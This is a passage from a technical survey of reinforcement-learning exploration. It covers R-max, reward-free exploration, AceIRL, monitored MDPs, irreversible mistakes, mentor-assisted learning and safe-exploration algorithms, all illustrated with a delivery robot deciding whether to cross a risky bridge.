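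One of the two plans is always worth following. Suppose engineers have repaired the bridge so that p = 0.9, and the robot knows only the road. The best policy earns 3.6 per trip and the road earns 1. The difference of 2.6 must come from trips that leave the known states. No trip earns more than 4, so at least 65 per cent of the best policy's trips must leave them. The robot can therefore find a plan that is likely to reach an unknown state. Exploration eventually ends because there are finitely many states and each needs a limited number of visits.

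*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removes the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Its agent assumes that any action it has not tried often enough earns the largest possible reward from then on, and it acts optimally in this fictitious model. Either this policy is close to optimal in the real environment, or it leads the agent to try an action it knows too little about.

An R-max robot that takes 4 as the largest reward will keep trying to cross the bridge until the bridge counts as known. Suppose p is 0.2 again, the designer replaces the robot after each fall, and the bridge counts as known after ten attempts. The robot will fall about eight times. If it arrives twice, it estimates that an attempt is worth 0.8 and goes back to the road. But about one time in three, it arrives at least three times by luck, estimates that an attempt is worth 1.2 or more, and takes the bridge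 from then on.

The proof avoids such bad luck with a far higher threshold. For three states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards up to 4 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives about 110 billion crossings, which is too many to be a useful setting for a real robot. The theorem matters because the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas an agent that moves at random can need exponentially many steps to reach a distant reward.

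### Learning the dynamics before anyone supplies a reward

E3 and R-max explore to find a good policy for one reward function, which the agent observes as it acts. An agent that learns the reward from people may have to plan for many candidate rewards, and exploring again for each one would be wasteful. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two phases. The agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to find a good policy for each using the data it has already collected.

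In the first phase, the algorithm sets its own rewards. For each state and each step of an episode, it gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that collect this reward. It then gathers data by choosing among all these policies at random, and estimates the dynamics by counting the observed transitions.

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore a state if every policy is very unlikely to reach it. With 20 states, episodes of 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted error of 1 out of a maximum return of 10, their cut-off is one episode in 4,000. This is safe only because the rewards are bounded. If a rare state could reduce the return a thousand times more than an ordinary mistake, ignoring it could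 reduce the return by far more than the permitted error.

Preparing for every reward takes more episodes than preparing for one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning a good policy for a single given reward takes SAH²/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the accuracy. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least S times as many. With 5 actions in the example above, the number rises from 10,000 episodes to 200,000. They don't count extra episodes for learning the reward, because an agent that visits every important state and action that often would learn the reward anyway, provided that it observes the reward at each visit.

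A method that counts visits to every state fails when there are too many states to visit, but several methods avoid this.

- If a short list of d features describes the dynamics, the agent can explore by rewarding itself for uncertainty, as in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). For exploration with linear features, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound of order d³H⁶/ε², which does not contain the number of states at all.
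- Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, keeps a set of models that all fit the data and seeks out situations where their predictions disagree. His guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are among the candidate models and that the planner is perfect.
- Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, train one world model on many variants of an environment and collect more data in the variants where they estimate its errors to be largest.

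Rigter and colleagues also bound how much a policy planned in the world model can lose under any later reward. The bound is 4γ/(1−γ)² times the model's average error in next-state probabilities, measured under the exploration policy that makes this error as large as possible. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 360. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the average error is below 2.8 per cent. In their experiments on simulated control from images, choosing environments by estimated error gave more robust policies than several alternatives did.

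### Sampling at will and having to travel

A generative model lets an agent choose any state and action and sample what happens next. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues assumed this access in their 2021 analysis of inverse reinforcement learning. It would let the robot sample the last plank of the bridge a thousand times without leaving the depot. A robot that has to explore its environment must reach that plank first, and it may no longer need the samples it collects on the way.

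Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL, which explores in rounds to estimate the feasible reward set, for an agent that must reach a state to learn about it. The agent starts each episode in the same state, takes H steps, and sees the expert's recommended action at every state it reaches. After each round of several episodes, AceIRL does the following.

1. It estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action led to each next state, and it estimates the expert's policy from the recommendations.
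2. For each state, action and step h, it computes how far the inferred reward could be from the truth: C = (H − h) × R_max × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)). Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of visits, and ℓ is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem and with n.
3. It works backwards from the last step to find the largest total uncertainty that a policy could meet on its way through the estimated dynamics. This is the planning calculation from the first section with C in place of the reward.
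4. It stops if four times this total, measured at the starting state, is no more than the target accuracy ε. Otherwise it chooses a policy for the next round.

The simplest version, AceIRL Greedy, follows the policy with the largest total uncertainty. If the robot has spent its first rounds mostly on the road, the bridge has the fewest visits and the largest C. The robot therefore goes there next, even though the person avoids the bridge.

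The full algorithm makes two changes. It predicts how much a whole round of visits would reduce the uncertainty, because the tenth visit to a place in one round gives less information than the first. It also ignores policies that look clearly worse than the best one under its current estimates, so the robot stops trying a crossing once it looks bad enough. This reduces the number of samples needed for the present bridge, but it may leave the robot knowing little about the far bank when the bridge changes.

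### How many samples the guarantee requires

For uniform sampling with a generative model, Lindner and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

H⁵ R_max² S A / ε².

A problem with 20 states and 5 actions has SA = 100 state-action pairs. The reward may differ at each of H = 10 steps, so there are 1,000 entries to estimate, which accounts for the first factor of H. Errors add up over the 10 steps, so a target accuracy of ε = 1 requires each entry to be accurate to ε/H = 0.1. With rewards up to R_max = 1, an error in the next-state probabilities affects later rewards worth up to H × R_max = 10, so the probabilities must be accurate to about 0.01. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this accuracy takes about 10,000 samples per entry, or 10 million for all 1,000 entries.

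Halving ε multiplies this count by 4, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 32. If the reward is the same at every step, one factor of H disappears and the count drops to a million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are not small here. With a failure probability of 10 per cent, the formula for C gives roughly 3 billion samples.

AceIRL has a worst-case bound of the same order without a generative model. This is a strong result, because it means that having to reach states by acting changes the sample count by at most constant and logarithmic factors. But the dependence on S may be too optimistic. Jin and colleagues' lower bound for the closely related reward-free problem grows with S². To cover every feasible reward at once, the formula for C has to bound the total error over all possible next states. For a given number of visits, that error can grow with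 the square root of the number of next states. The formula has no such term, so the true requirement may be up to S times larger.

The second bound depends on the problem. It replaces the worst-case count by

H⁴ R_max² S A ε′² / (A_min² ε²)

whenever this is smaller. Here ε′ is the accuracy that AceIRL had reached one round before it stopped, and A_min is the smallest loss from a wrong action. If A_min is 1 and ε′ is 2, the count falls from 10 million to 4 million. If the best wrong action costs only 0.2, as the bridge does when p = 0.2 and R = 4, the formula gives 100 million and the worst-case bound is the better one. Problems with clear-cut advice are therefore easier. However, Lindner and colleagues print the minimum over all actions, and the expert's own actions have a loss of zero. The formula makes sense only for the actions the expert avoids, while the proof uses it for all of them,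 so it is safer to read it as a guide to which problems are easy than as a firm count.

### Experiments with AceIRL

The experiments used a simulated expert who always took the best action. In Four Paths, the agent starts at the centre of four arms, each ten states long, with a reward of 1 at the end of one arm. Each action fails with its own probability of up to 0.3, and a failed action moves the agent the opposite way. Double Chain is a line of 31 states with the start in the middle and the reward at one end. Episodes in both environments last 20 steps. The other three environments have 6 to 9 states.

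The table gives the average number of samples, over 50 runs, needed to bring the normalised regret below 0.4, where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The first two methods have a generative model. TRAVEL is the sampling method that Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed in 2021. AceIRL and TRAVEL updated their plans after every 50 episodes' worth of samples in the two larger environments and after every episode in the others.

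| Environment | Uniform sampling | TRAVEL | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

AceIRL needed about 40 per cent fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about 50 per cent fewer in Double Chain. In both environments it still needed almost six times as many as uniform sampling with a generative model, so having to travel to states adds many samples in practice even where the bounds have the same order. How the agent explored made almost no difference in the random MDPs and the gridworld, which are small enough for it to cover without planning its exploration. AceIRL Greedy did worse than random exploration in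 Four Paths. The full algorithm also lost most of its advantage there when it updated its plan only every 200 episodes (16,160 samples).

AceIRL reached the threshold long before its guarantee could have applied. Four Paths has 3,280 combinations of state, action and step. At a failure probability of 10 per cent, C stays at its maximum for each combination until the agent has visited it about 193 times, so 10,780 samples can bring C below its maximum for at most 55 combinations. The experiments therefore support the exploration strategy but provide little evidence about the stopping rule.

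They also don't show whether the inferred reward transfers to new dynamics, because the regret in the table was measured in the same environment where the expert gave advice. An agent that followed the advice there would have had zero regret.

### When seeing the reward has a price

An agent may have to use resources to find out how well it did, for instance by running a medical test or taking up a person's time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which the agent always receives its reward but sees it only if it accepts a penalty c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus the penalties.

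Suppose the robot knows that p = 0.2 but thinks that parcel B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. A crossing is then worth 0.4 or 1.6, which averages 1, the same as the road. If the robot knew R, it would earn 1 or 1.6 per trip, an average gain of 0.3. Knowing R is therefore worth 30 with 100 trips to go and 0.3 with one trip to go. Krueger and colleagues show that in the simplest problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among fixed options, it should pay to observe the reward for a while and then stop for good. If it skips a payment, it faces the same choice again with the same information and less time to use what it would learn.

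Charging a fee to see rewards also slows learning. An ordinary agent that tries the worse of two nearly equal options loses only the small difference between them, but an agent charged for seeing the result loses the fee each time, however small that difference is. In the worst case, its regret after n choices grows like n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2), which for a million choices, ignoring constants, is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

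Optimism no longer works either. An agent that picks whatever might earn the most never pays for an observation, because paying only lowers what it earns, as with the monitoring button in the first section. Valuing observations one at a time doesn't help, because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, and let it pay only if the total fee is small compared with the regret it expects from committing now.

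Knowing the dynamics helps an agent decide which rewards are worth the fee to learn. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward attached to that position cannot affect any choice and is not worth asking about. The agent can learn the dynamics without paying the fee, and Krueger and colleagues point out that it may be best to do so before asking about any reward. In contrast to the chess example, Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give one in which the paths divide early, so every reward bears on the first choice and the agent should ask about all of them.

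The experiments of Krueger and colleagues are small, and their agents knew the dynamics. In an environment with a long unavoidable stretch, methods that estimated the value of learning each reward separately did best because they did not ask about that stretch. In a simple chain, these methods asked too often and did worse. When the fee for asking in the chain was high, never asking did remarkably well. The estimates also leave out the expense of reaching a state to ask about it. In the robot example, this could be the largest expense, since four robots are lost on average before one reaches the far bank.

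### Rewards the agent may never see

In a monitored MDP, which Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, a monitor in the agent's surroundings determines which rewards the agent sees. The monitor has its own states and can impose its own penalties. For example, when a supervisor goes home, the task stays the same but the agent no longer sees how well it is doing. *Beyond Optimism* describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, and sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum, so it takes the near one and never presses the button. This happens even though the agent sees its reward at almost all other steps.

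If the agent can see every reward under some circumstances, it can eventually learn the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* also covers the case where some rewards can never be seen. Suppose a robot can cross a river to make deliveries, but nobody ever records the deliveries on the far bank. The usual optimistic bonus for an action shrinks as the agent observes more of its rewards. The robot never observes the rewards for these deliveries, so the bonus stays large and the robot keeps crossing forever.

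The algorithm in that paper assumes the lowest possible reward wherever the agent has never seen one. On its own, this assumption would make the agent avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore alternates between acting on this assumption and searching only for unseen rewards, and it stops searching after enough failed attempts. The agent ends up with a minimax policy, the best policy for the worst case that fits its observations. The robot would stay on the road even if parcel B were actually worth 100.

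The paper proves the first bound on how many samples this takes, and reports faster learning than the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* in more than four dozen benchmarks. The guarantee assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, so it does not cover a person who sometimes gives a wrong score. If the agent can never see any reward, assuming the worst gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls this case hopeless. Such an agent would need another source of evidence, such as demonstrations.

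### Samples, harm and resets

The bounds for AceIRL and reward-free exploration are on the number of samples, and a fall into the river counts as one sample, just like a safe trip along the road. AceIRL's 10,780 samples in Four Paths amount to 539 episodes. If one of the four paths had been a bridge with p = 0.2 and a quarter of the episodes had used it, about 108 robots would have ended up in the river. In the reward-free setting, nothing that happens during the exploration phase affects the agent's score. R-max does count the reward earned while learning, but averages it over a run long enough for early losses to become negligible.

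The damage is even harder to see when learning is split into episodes, because each one starts with a working robot at the depot. The Chain, one of the test environments for AceIRL, has a state that is close to a trap. Even the best action gets the agent out of it only 5 per cent of the time, so leaving would take 20 steps on average. But an episode lasts only 10 steps, and the reset then frees the agent.

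Kearns and Singh stress that E3, unlike earlier work, does not give the agent a "reset" button. But their guarantee for discounted rewards is that the agent eventually has a nearly optimal policy from whatever state it is then in. A robot at the bottom of the river meets this guarantee even if it does nothing, since no policy earns anything from there. Under the R-max guarantee, the agent is measured against the best value it could secure from the worst starting state, which in this example is also the river. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this standard by arguing that an agent can learn to choose well in a state only if it can return there often enough to compare its options. They say their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

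## The cost of exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

The guarantees for E3 and R-max do not account for a fall into the river, but a standard for high-stakes settings must. Regret can account for the fall, but only if it compares the agent with a policy that might never have fallen.

### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Regret over T steps is the expected total reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent, when both start from the same state. The reference is usually the optimal policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the policy of a mentor, who need not be optimal. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per step tends to 0 as T grows.

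Suppose the bridge always collapses and a robot tries it on its first trip. If the owner has a replacement that keeps to the road from then on, the total regret is 1 after the first trip and still 1 after a thousand. If the owner has only one robot, the total regret after a thousand trips is 1,000, and the average per trip stays at 1.

No algorithm can rule this out by being clever. Plaut and colleagues show why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no clue which is which. Whatever odds the agent gives the two actions, there is a version of the problem where it ends up in Hell at least half the time. Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. The most common is that the agent can make up for every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues find it in three forms:

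- Something resets the agent at regular intervals.
- The agent can get from every state to every other under some policy. Researchers call such an environment ergodic or communicating.
- The analysis compares the agent with the reference policy only on the states the agent actually reaches, so it ignores what the agent lost by getting there.

Without resets, a single mistake can cause a large loss. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) constructs a problem where only one action is valid at the start, and any other sends the agent to a "cemetery" state for the rest of the episode. With ten actions and episodes worth 100, every algorithm has a regret of at least 250 in the worst case. This is a one-time loss of two and a half episodes' reward if the agent can reset, but an agent that cannot reset and picks at random has a nine in ten chance of losing everything on its first action.

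The average chance of catastrophe per step can tend to 0 even when catastrophe is almost certain over the whole run. Suppose the chance is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Over 1,000 steps the average is only 0.65 per cent, and it keeps falling with more steps. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1 in 1,001. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by this product. They require the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run and the agent's to tend to 0 as the run gets longer.

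### The argument against exploring alone

The case against learning by unaided trial and error rests on three premises.

1. Some actions are irreversible.
2. Nothing the agent has seen beforehand marks them out.
3. The agent can learn what an action does only by taking it.

If all three hold, an agent that tries everything will eventually run into a catastrophe, but an agent that leaves some actions untried may miss the best policy.

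Some actions are irreversible, but this can depend on whose perspective is considered. A fall that destroys a robot is irreversible for that robot, but perhaps not for an owner who has forty more. People can also limit the harm that mistakes cause. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in use that no laboratory included.

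The claim that nothing marks the dangerous actions probably fails most often. Rotten planks tend to look rotten, and a slope that is too steep usually has a fairly steep slope next to it. An agent can also learn about reversibility from records. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and others that uses the order of states. If one state always comes before another, the agent can infer there is no way back from the second to the first. This only works if the records contain the dangerous state, so an agent could not learn about the danger of rivers from a log of successful deliveries.

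The robot also doesn't have to cross the bridge to learn about it. It could watch a loaded cart cross, read an engineer's report, ask a person, or predict the crossing in a world model. Plaut and colleagues prove that a mentor's help can be enough under certain conditions, and Reddy and colleagues had users label dangers in imagined trajectories. But all of these methods depend on information that somebody or something already has, so the argument still holds if nobody has ever crossed the bridge and nothing resembles it.

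The conclusion that an agent that tries everything will meet a catastrophe also depends on repetition. A robot will probably be fine if it makes one crossing with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but not if it keeps making that crossing indefinitely.

### What it takes to learn p by crossing

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of crossings that will pin down p, whatever p is. After n independent crossings, the chance that the observed share of successes differs from p by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). For an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

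n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.1²) = 184.4,

or 185 crossings. At p = 0.2, they lose about 148 robots.

Even this may not be enough to choose between the bridge and the road. With R = 4 and a new robot for each trip, the bridge is better when p is above 0.25. Telling p = 0.2 from p = 0.25 requires an estimate with an error below 0.05, which takes 738 crossings and loses about 590 robots.

A safer bridge loses fewer robots, but a single robot would still probably not survive the experiment. At p = 0.99, it survives 185 crossings with probability 0.99¹⁸⁵, or about 0.16. An error of 0.1 is also too coarse for this bridge, because it doesn't separate a risk of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent takes 299 crossings in a row without a fall. If the risk is exactly 1 per cent, a robot has a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

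### When a crossing is worth the risk

An agent rarely needs a precise estimate, though. It needs to know whether a crossing, or a question, is worth more than it costs.

Suppose one robot has 100 trips to make and R is known to be 4. The bridge is either always safe or always fatal, with equal probability. Losing the robot costs L and ends all deliveries. The robot could also pay c to ask someone who knows whether the bridge is safe.

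| Plan | If the bridge is safe | If the bridge is fatal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Try the bridge on the first trip | 400 | −L | 200 − L/2 |
| Ask, then choose | 400 − c | 100 − c | 250 − c |

Trying the bridge beats never crossing if 200 − L/2 is more than 100, which means L is below 200. Asking beats never crossing if c is below 150, and it beats trying if c is below 50 + L/2. Asking is therefore the best choice when c is below 50 + L/2 if L is below 200, and when c is below 150 if L is above 200. The limit on c stops rising at L = 200 because a robot that would not risk the bridge anyway gains nothing from learning that it is fatal. Even when L = 0, the answer is worth 50, because half the time it keeps the robot able to make 100 deliveries by road.

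If the robot is going to try the bridge, it should do so at once, because each trip it delays earns 1 on the road but gives up an average of 2 on the bridge. For a robot, L, the loss if the bridge collapses, might equal the value of a few hundred deliveries. If the bridge could collapse onto a crowded boat, L is so large that the robot should either ask or stay on the road.

The calculation depends heavily on the robot knowing that the chances are even and that one crossing shows whether all later crossings will succeed. Suppose instead that p could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The robot's first crossing still succeeds half the time. But after one success, the next crossing fails one time in three, and the chance of surviving all 100 crossings is only 1 in 101. A robot that crosses on every trip earns about 17 on average instead of 200, before we subtract anything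 for losing the robot.

Learning p exactly would not help much either. With one robot and 100 trips, always crossing the bridge beats always taking the road only if p is above about 0.96, even at L = 0. Someone who knew p and had to choose between those two plans would choose the bridge in only about 4% of cases.

So two beliefs that make the same prediction about the first crossing can lead to different decisions about whether to make it. The robot can't check which belief is right without crossing, and it can't keep checking after a fall. Its prior therefore matters much more here than in ordinary learning, where enough data would correct it.

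### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that do not rely on a prior in this way. They consider environments with no resets and no fixed list of states, and assume only that a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current situation. This is a weak requirement, since an agent in a trap meets it.

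The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, an assumption called "No Heaven". Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with more than negligible probability.

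The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps returning to the bridge but stops crossing after a thousand attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the next crossing. There the agent would fall short of the best value every time it passed the bridge, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep crossing without end. If each attempt carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0. With a 1 per cent risk per attempt, the chance of survival falls below 1 per cent after 459 attempts.

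Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average. They also show that the results hold for existing agents of both kinds even when "No Heaven" is false.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. An agent might explore so rarely that neither happens during any real deployment. "Incapacitated" is also a strong word for some of the cases it covers. A delivery robot that can no longer reach the river, where it could be destroyed, may still work perfectly. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word would not suit a chess program, but they think that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of self-destruction would be a huge loss of ability.

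Cohen and colleagues largely agree with the objection that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, but he never tested it, even though this meant he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs can also choose to leave a possibility untested. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming, and thinks early dates are more likely than late ones. Values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try of the uncertain action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try at step 100 fails,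 the probability that the date will ever come drops to 1 in 103. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tries again.

Giving up is sensible if the prior is sensible. If the date was step 101, though, the agent will earn half of what it could have and never find out. The reply therefore replaces a guarantee about every environment with good performance in the environments the agent thinks likely, which seems better when the alternative is eventual destruction.

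Cohen and colleagues also built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of handing over tends to 0. In their test, each square of a 10 × 10 grid had a one in five chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee outscored the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents while handing over on about 7 per cent of steps. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it is not guaranteed to avoid traps when acting on its own beliefs.

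### Exploring only where return is possible

Another approach lets the agent explore alone but restricts where it may go. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticize authors for treating ergodicity as a harmless technicality, since most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ, averaged over its beliefs about the dynamics.

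To explore safely, an agent must know which route back is safe. Suppose a robot can reach an island safely, and two bridges lead back, one sound and one rotten. If the robot can't tell them apart, it has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly, even though it knows a safe route exists. A designer also can't ensure safety just by listing the safe states, because a policy may be safe if it passes through a state once but unsafe if it keeps going back.

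Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with its average estimate of the dynamics and subtracts a penalty wherever it is uncertain.

They tested this in simulation on a map of 2 square kilometres of Mars, where a rover could slide into craters it couldn't climb out of. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's heights.

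| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. So caution and learning don't always conflict, at least where getting trapped also ends the learning. But the rover that learned most was allowed up to a 30 per cent chance of never getting home, a risk few owners of a single rover would accept. The method also relied on satellite data for its initial beliefs and on measuring heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel say that learning about an action before taking it is critical for safety, so their method works because the argument's second and third premises don't hold for it.

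*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm called SafeMDP. The algorithm is given where each action leads but not which states are safe, apart from a starting set. It assumes that safety varies smoothly between states, with a known limit on how fast it can change.

Suppose a plank must hold 100 kg, the robot has found that one plank holds at least 150 kg, and strength changes by at most 20 kg per metre. Every plank within 2.5 metres is then strong enough. SafeMDP adds a state that it infers is safe in this way to its safe set only if the robot can also reach it from that set and get back through safe states. The robot then visits the most uncertain state that could help expand the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually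 maps everything it can safely reach. This guarantee relies on strength changing smoothly, so it would no longer hold if there were a single rotten plank among sound ones.

On another Martian map, SafeMDP covered more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version without the return requirement got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe move. These runs used narrower safety margins than the proof requires, because the full margins make the rover very cautious. Under the model, a state that only just qualifies as safe with the narrower margins has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe. The runs had some extra margin because the slope limit was set at 25°, although the rover could climb 30°.

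### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made safe exploration faster and extended it to unknown dynamics. SafeMDP uses a statistical model whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace this model with a weighted average that takes constant time to update. They report nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method and no violations. Their agent also learns an unknown reward, but only from states it has already certified as safe.

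*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that works without known dynamics. It needs a cautious policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator. SOOPER follows a more ambitious policy until the harm so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come, would exceed a budget. Then it switches temporarily to the cautious policy. In planning, SOOPER treats each switch as the end of the episode, which pushes it towards policies that don't trigger switches. In a test on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its budget throughout.

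| Method | Dynamics | What the agent needs at the start | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Uncertain | Accurate prior beliefs | Return home with a chosen probability, under those beliefs |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Known | Safe states and a smoothness limit | No unsafe state, with high probability |
| Murali and colleagues | Known | Safe states and a smoothness limit | The same, and near-optimal reward within the safe region |
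| Wendl and colleagues | Unknown | A safe policy, smoothness limits and resets | Average harm within budget in every episode, with high probability; sublinear regret |

SOOPER's guarantee comes closest to what the parcel robot needs, but its budget limits average harm. If a fall counts as 1 and the budget is 0.05, up to 5 per cent of episodes may end in the river, or 50 robots in 1,000 episodes. Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the probability of particular states and learning without resets are open problems.

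Other recent methods also depend on a safe place to start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent can explore unknown dynamics to any chosen accuracy while staying safe, provided it begins in a known safe set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) handles actions with random results but requires a guaranteed route back, a test that even a bridge with p = 0.99 would fail. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may be unable to reach some safe policies from its starting set through safe changes alone. Crossing a bridge that either holds or collapses as a whole can be such a policy. Even if the bridge would hold, the robot will take the road on all 100 trips and earn 100 instead of 400.

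Most of these methods also assume that the agent can measure how safe a state is, which means someone has already specified part of the reward, such as that steep slopes and collisions are bad. Moldovan and Abbeel's test needs only the dynamics, so it seems well suited to an unknown reward, but its result depends on what counts as getting back. A household robot can smash an heirloom vase, return to its charger and pass if the state records only the robot's position. If the state records every object in the house, the robot fails by making a cup of tea, because it can't put the tea back in the bag. The robot needs to know something about what the family values to tell which changes matter.

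## Expert help in place of exploration

The family knows which changes in the house matter, and the person at the depot knows to stay on the road. A robot that can use this knowledge may not need to explore at all. It can watch someone do the task before starting, or ask for help when it is unsure.

### Learning from demonstrations and failed attempts

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations. They were working on an autonomous helicopter and thought E3 impractical for it, because E3 deliberately steers towards whatever its model describes badly. Their own algorithm never explores on purpose:

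1. An expert performs the task several times. The agent records what happened and how much reward the expert earned.
2. The agent fits a model of the dynamics to all the data so far and computes the policy that looks best in this model.
3. The agent runs this policy for a number of real trials. If it earns nearly as much as the expert did, the agent stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and goes back to step 2.

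The number of failures is bounded because failed trials provide data about the states and actions that the model gets wrong, and there are a limited number of these to learn about. The demonstrations make the model accurate about the expert's policy. The agent could always have chosen that policy, so whatever it chooses instead must look about as good or better in the model. If the chosen policy then does clearly worse in reality, the model overestimated its value. That can only happen if the policy has a real chance of reaching states and actions that the model gets wrong.

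With S states, A actions, H steps per trial and rewards up to R_max, the agent comes within α of the expert's return after a number of failed policies of order

H⁵ R_max³ S³ A / α³

at most, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the three-state problem in which R-max needed 110 billion crossings, with two actions and a 10 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the full formula allows about 13 quadrillion failed policies. As with R-max, the theorem matters because the growth is polynomial.

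The proof assumes a finite set of states, or dynamics that are linear in known features. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward and that every trial starts afresh. Abbeel and Ng point out that even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the parts of the environment that a good policy would use.

Their case against deliberate exploration comes partly from experience. Their first helicopter crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies they had computed to fly as well as possible ever deliberately flew the helicopter so roughly.

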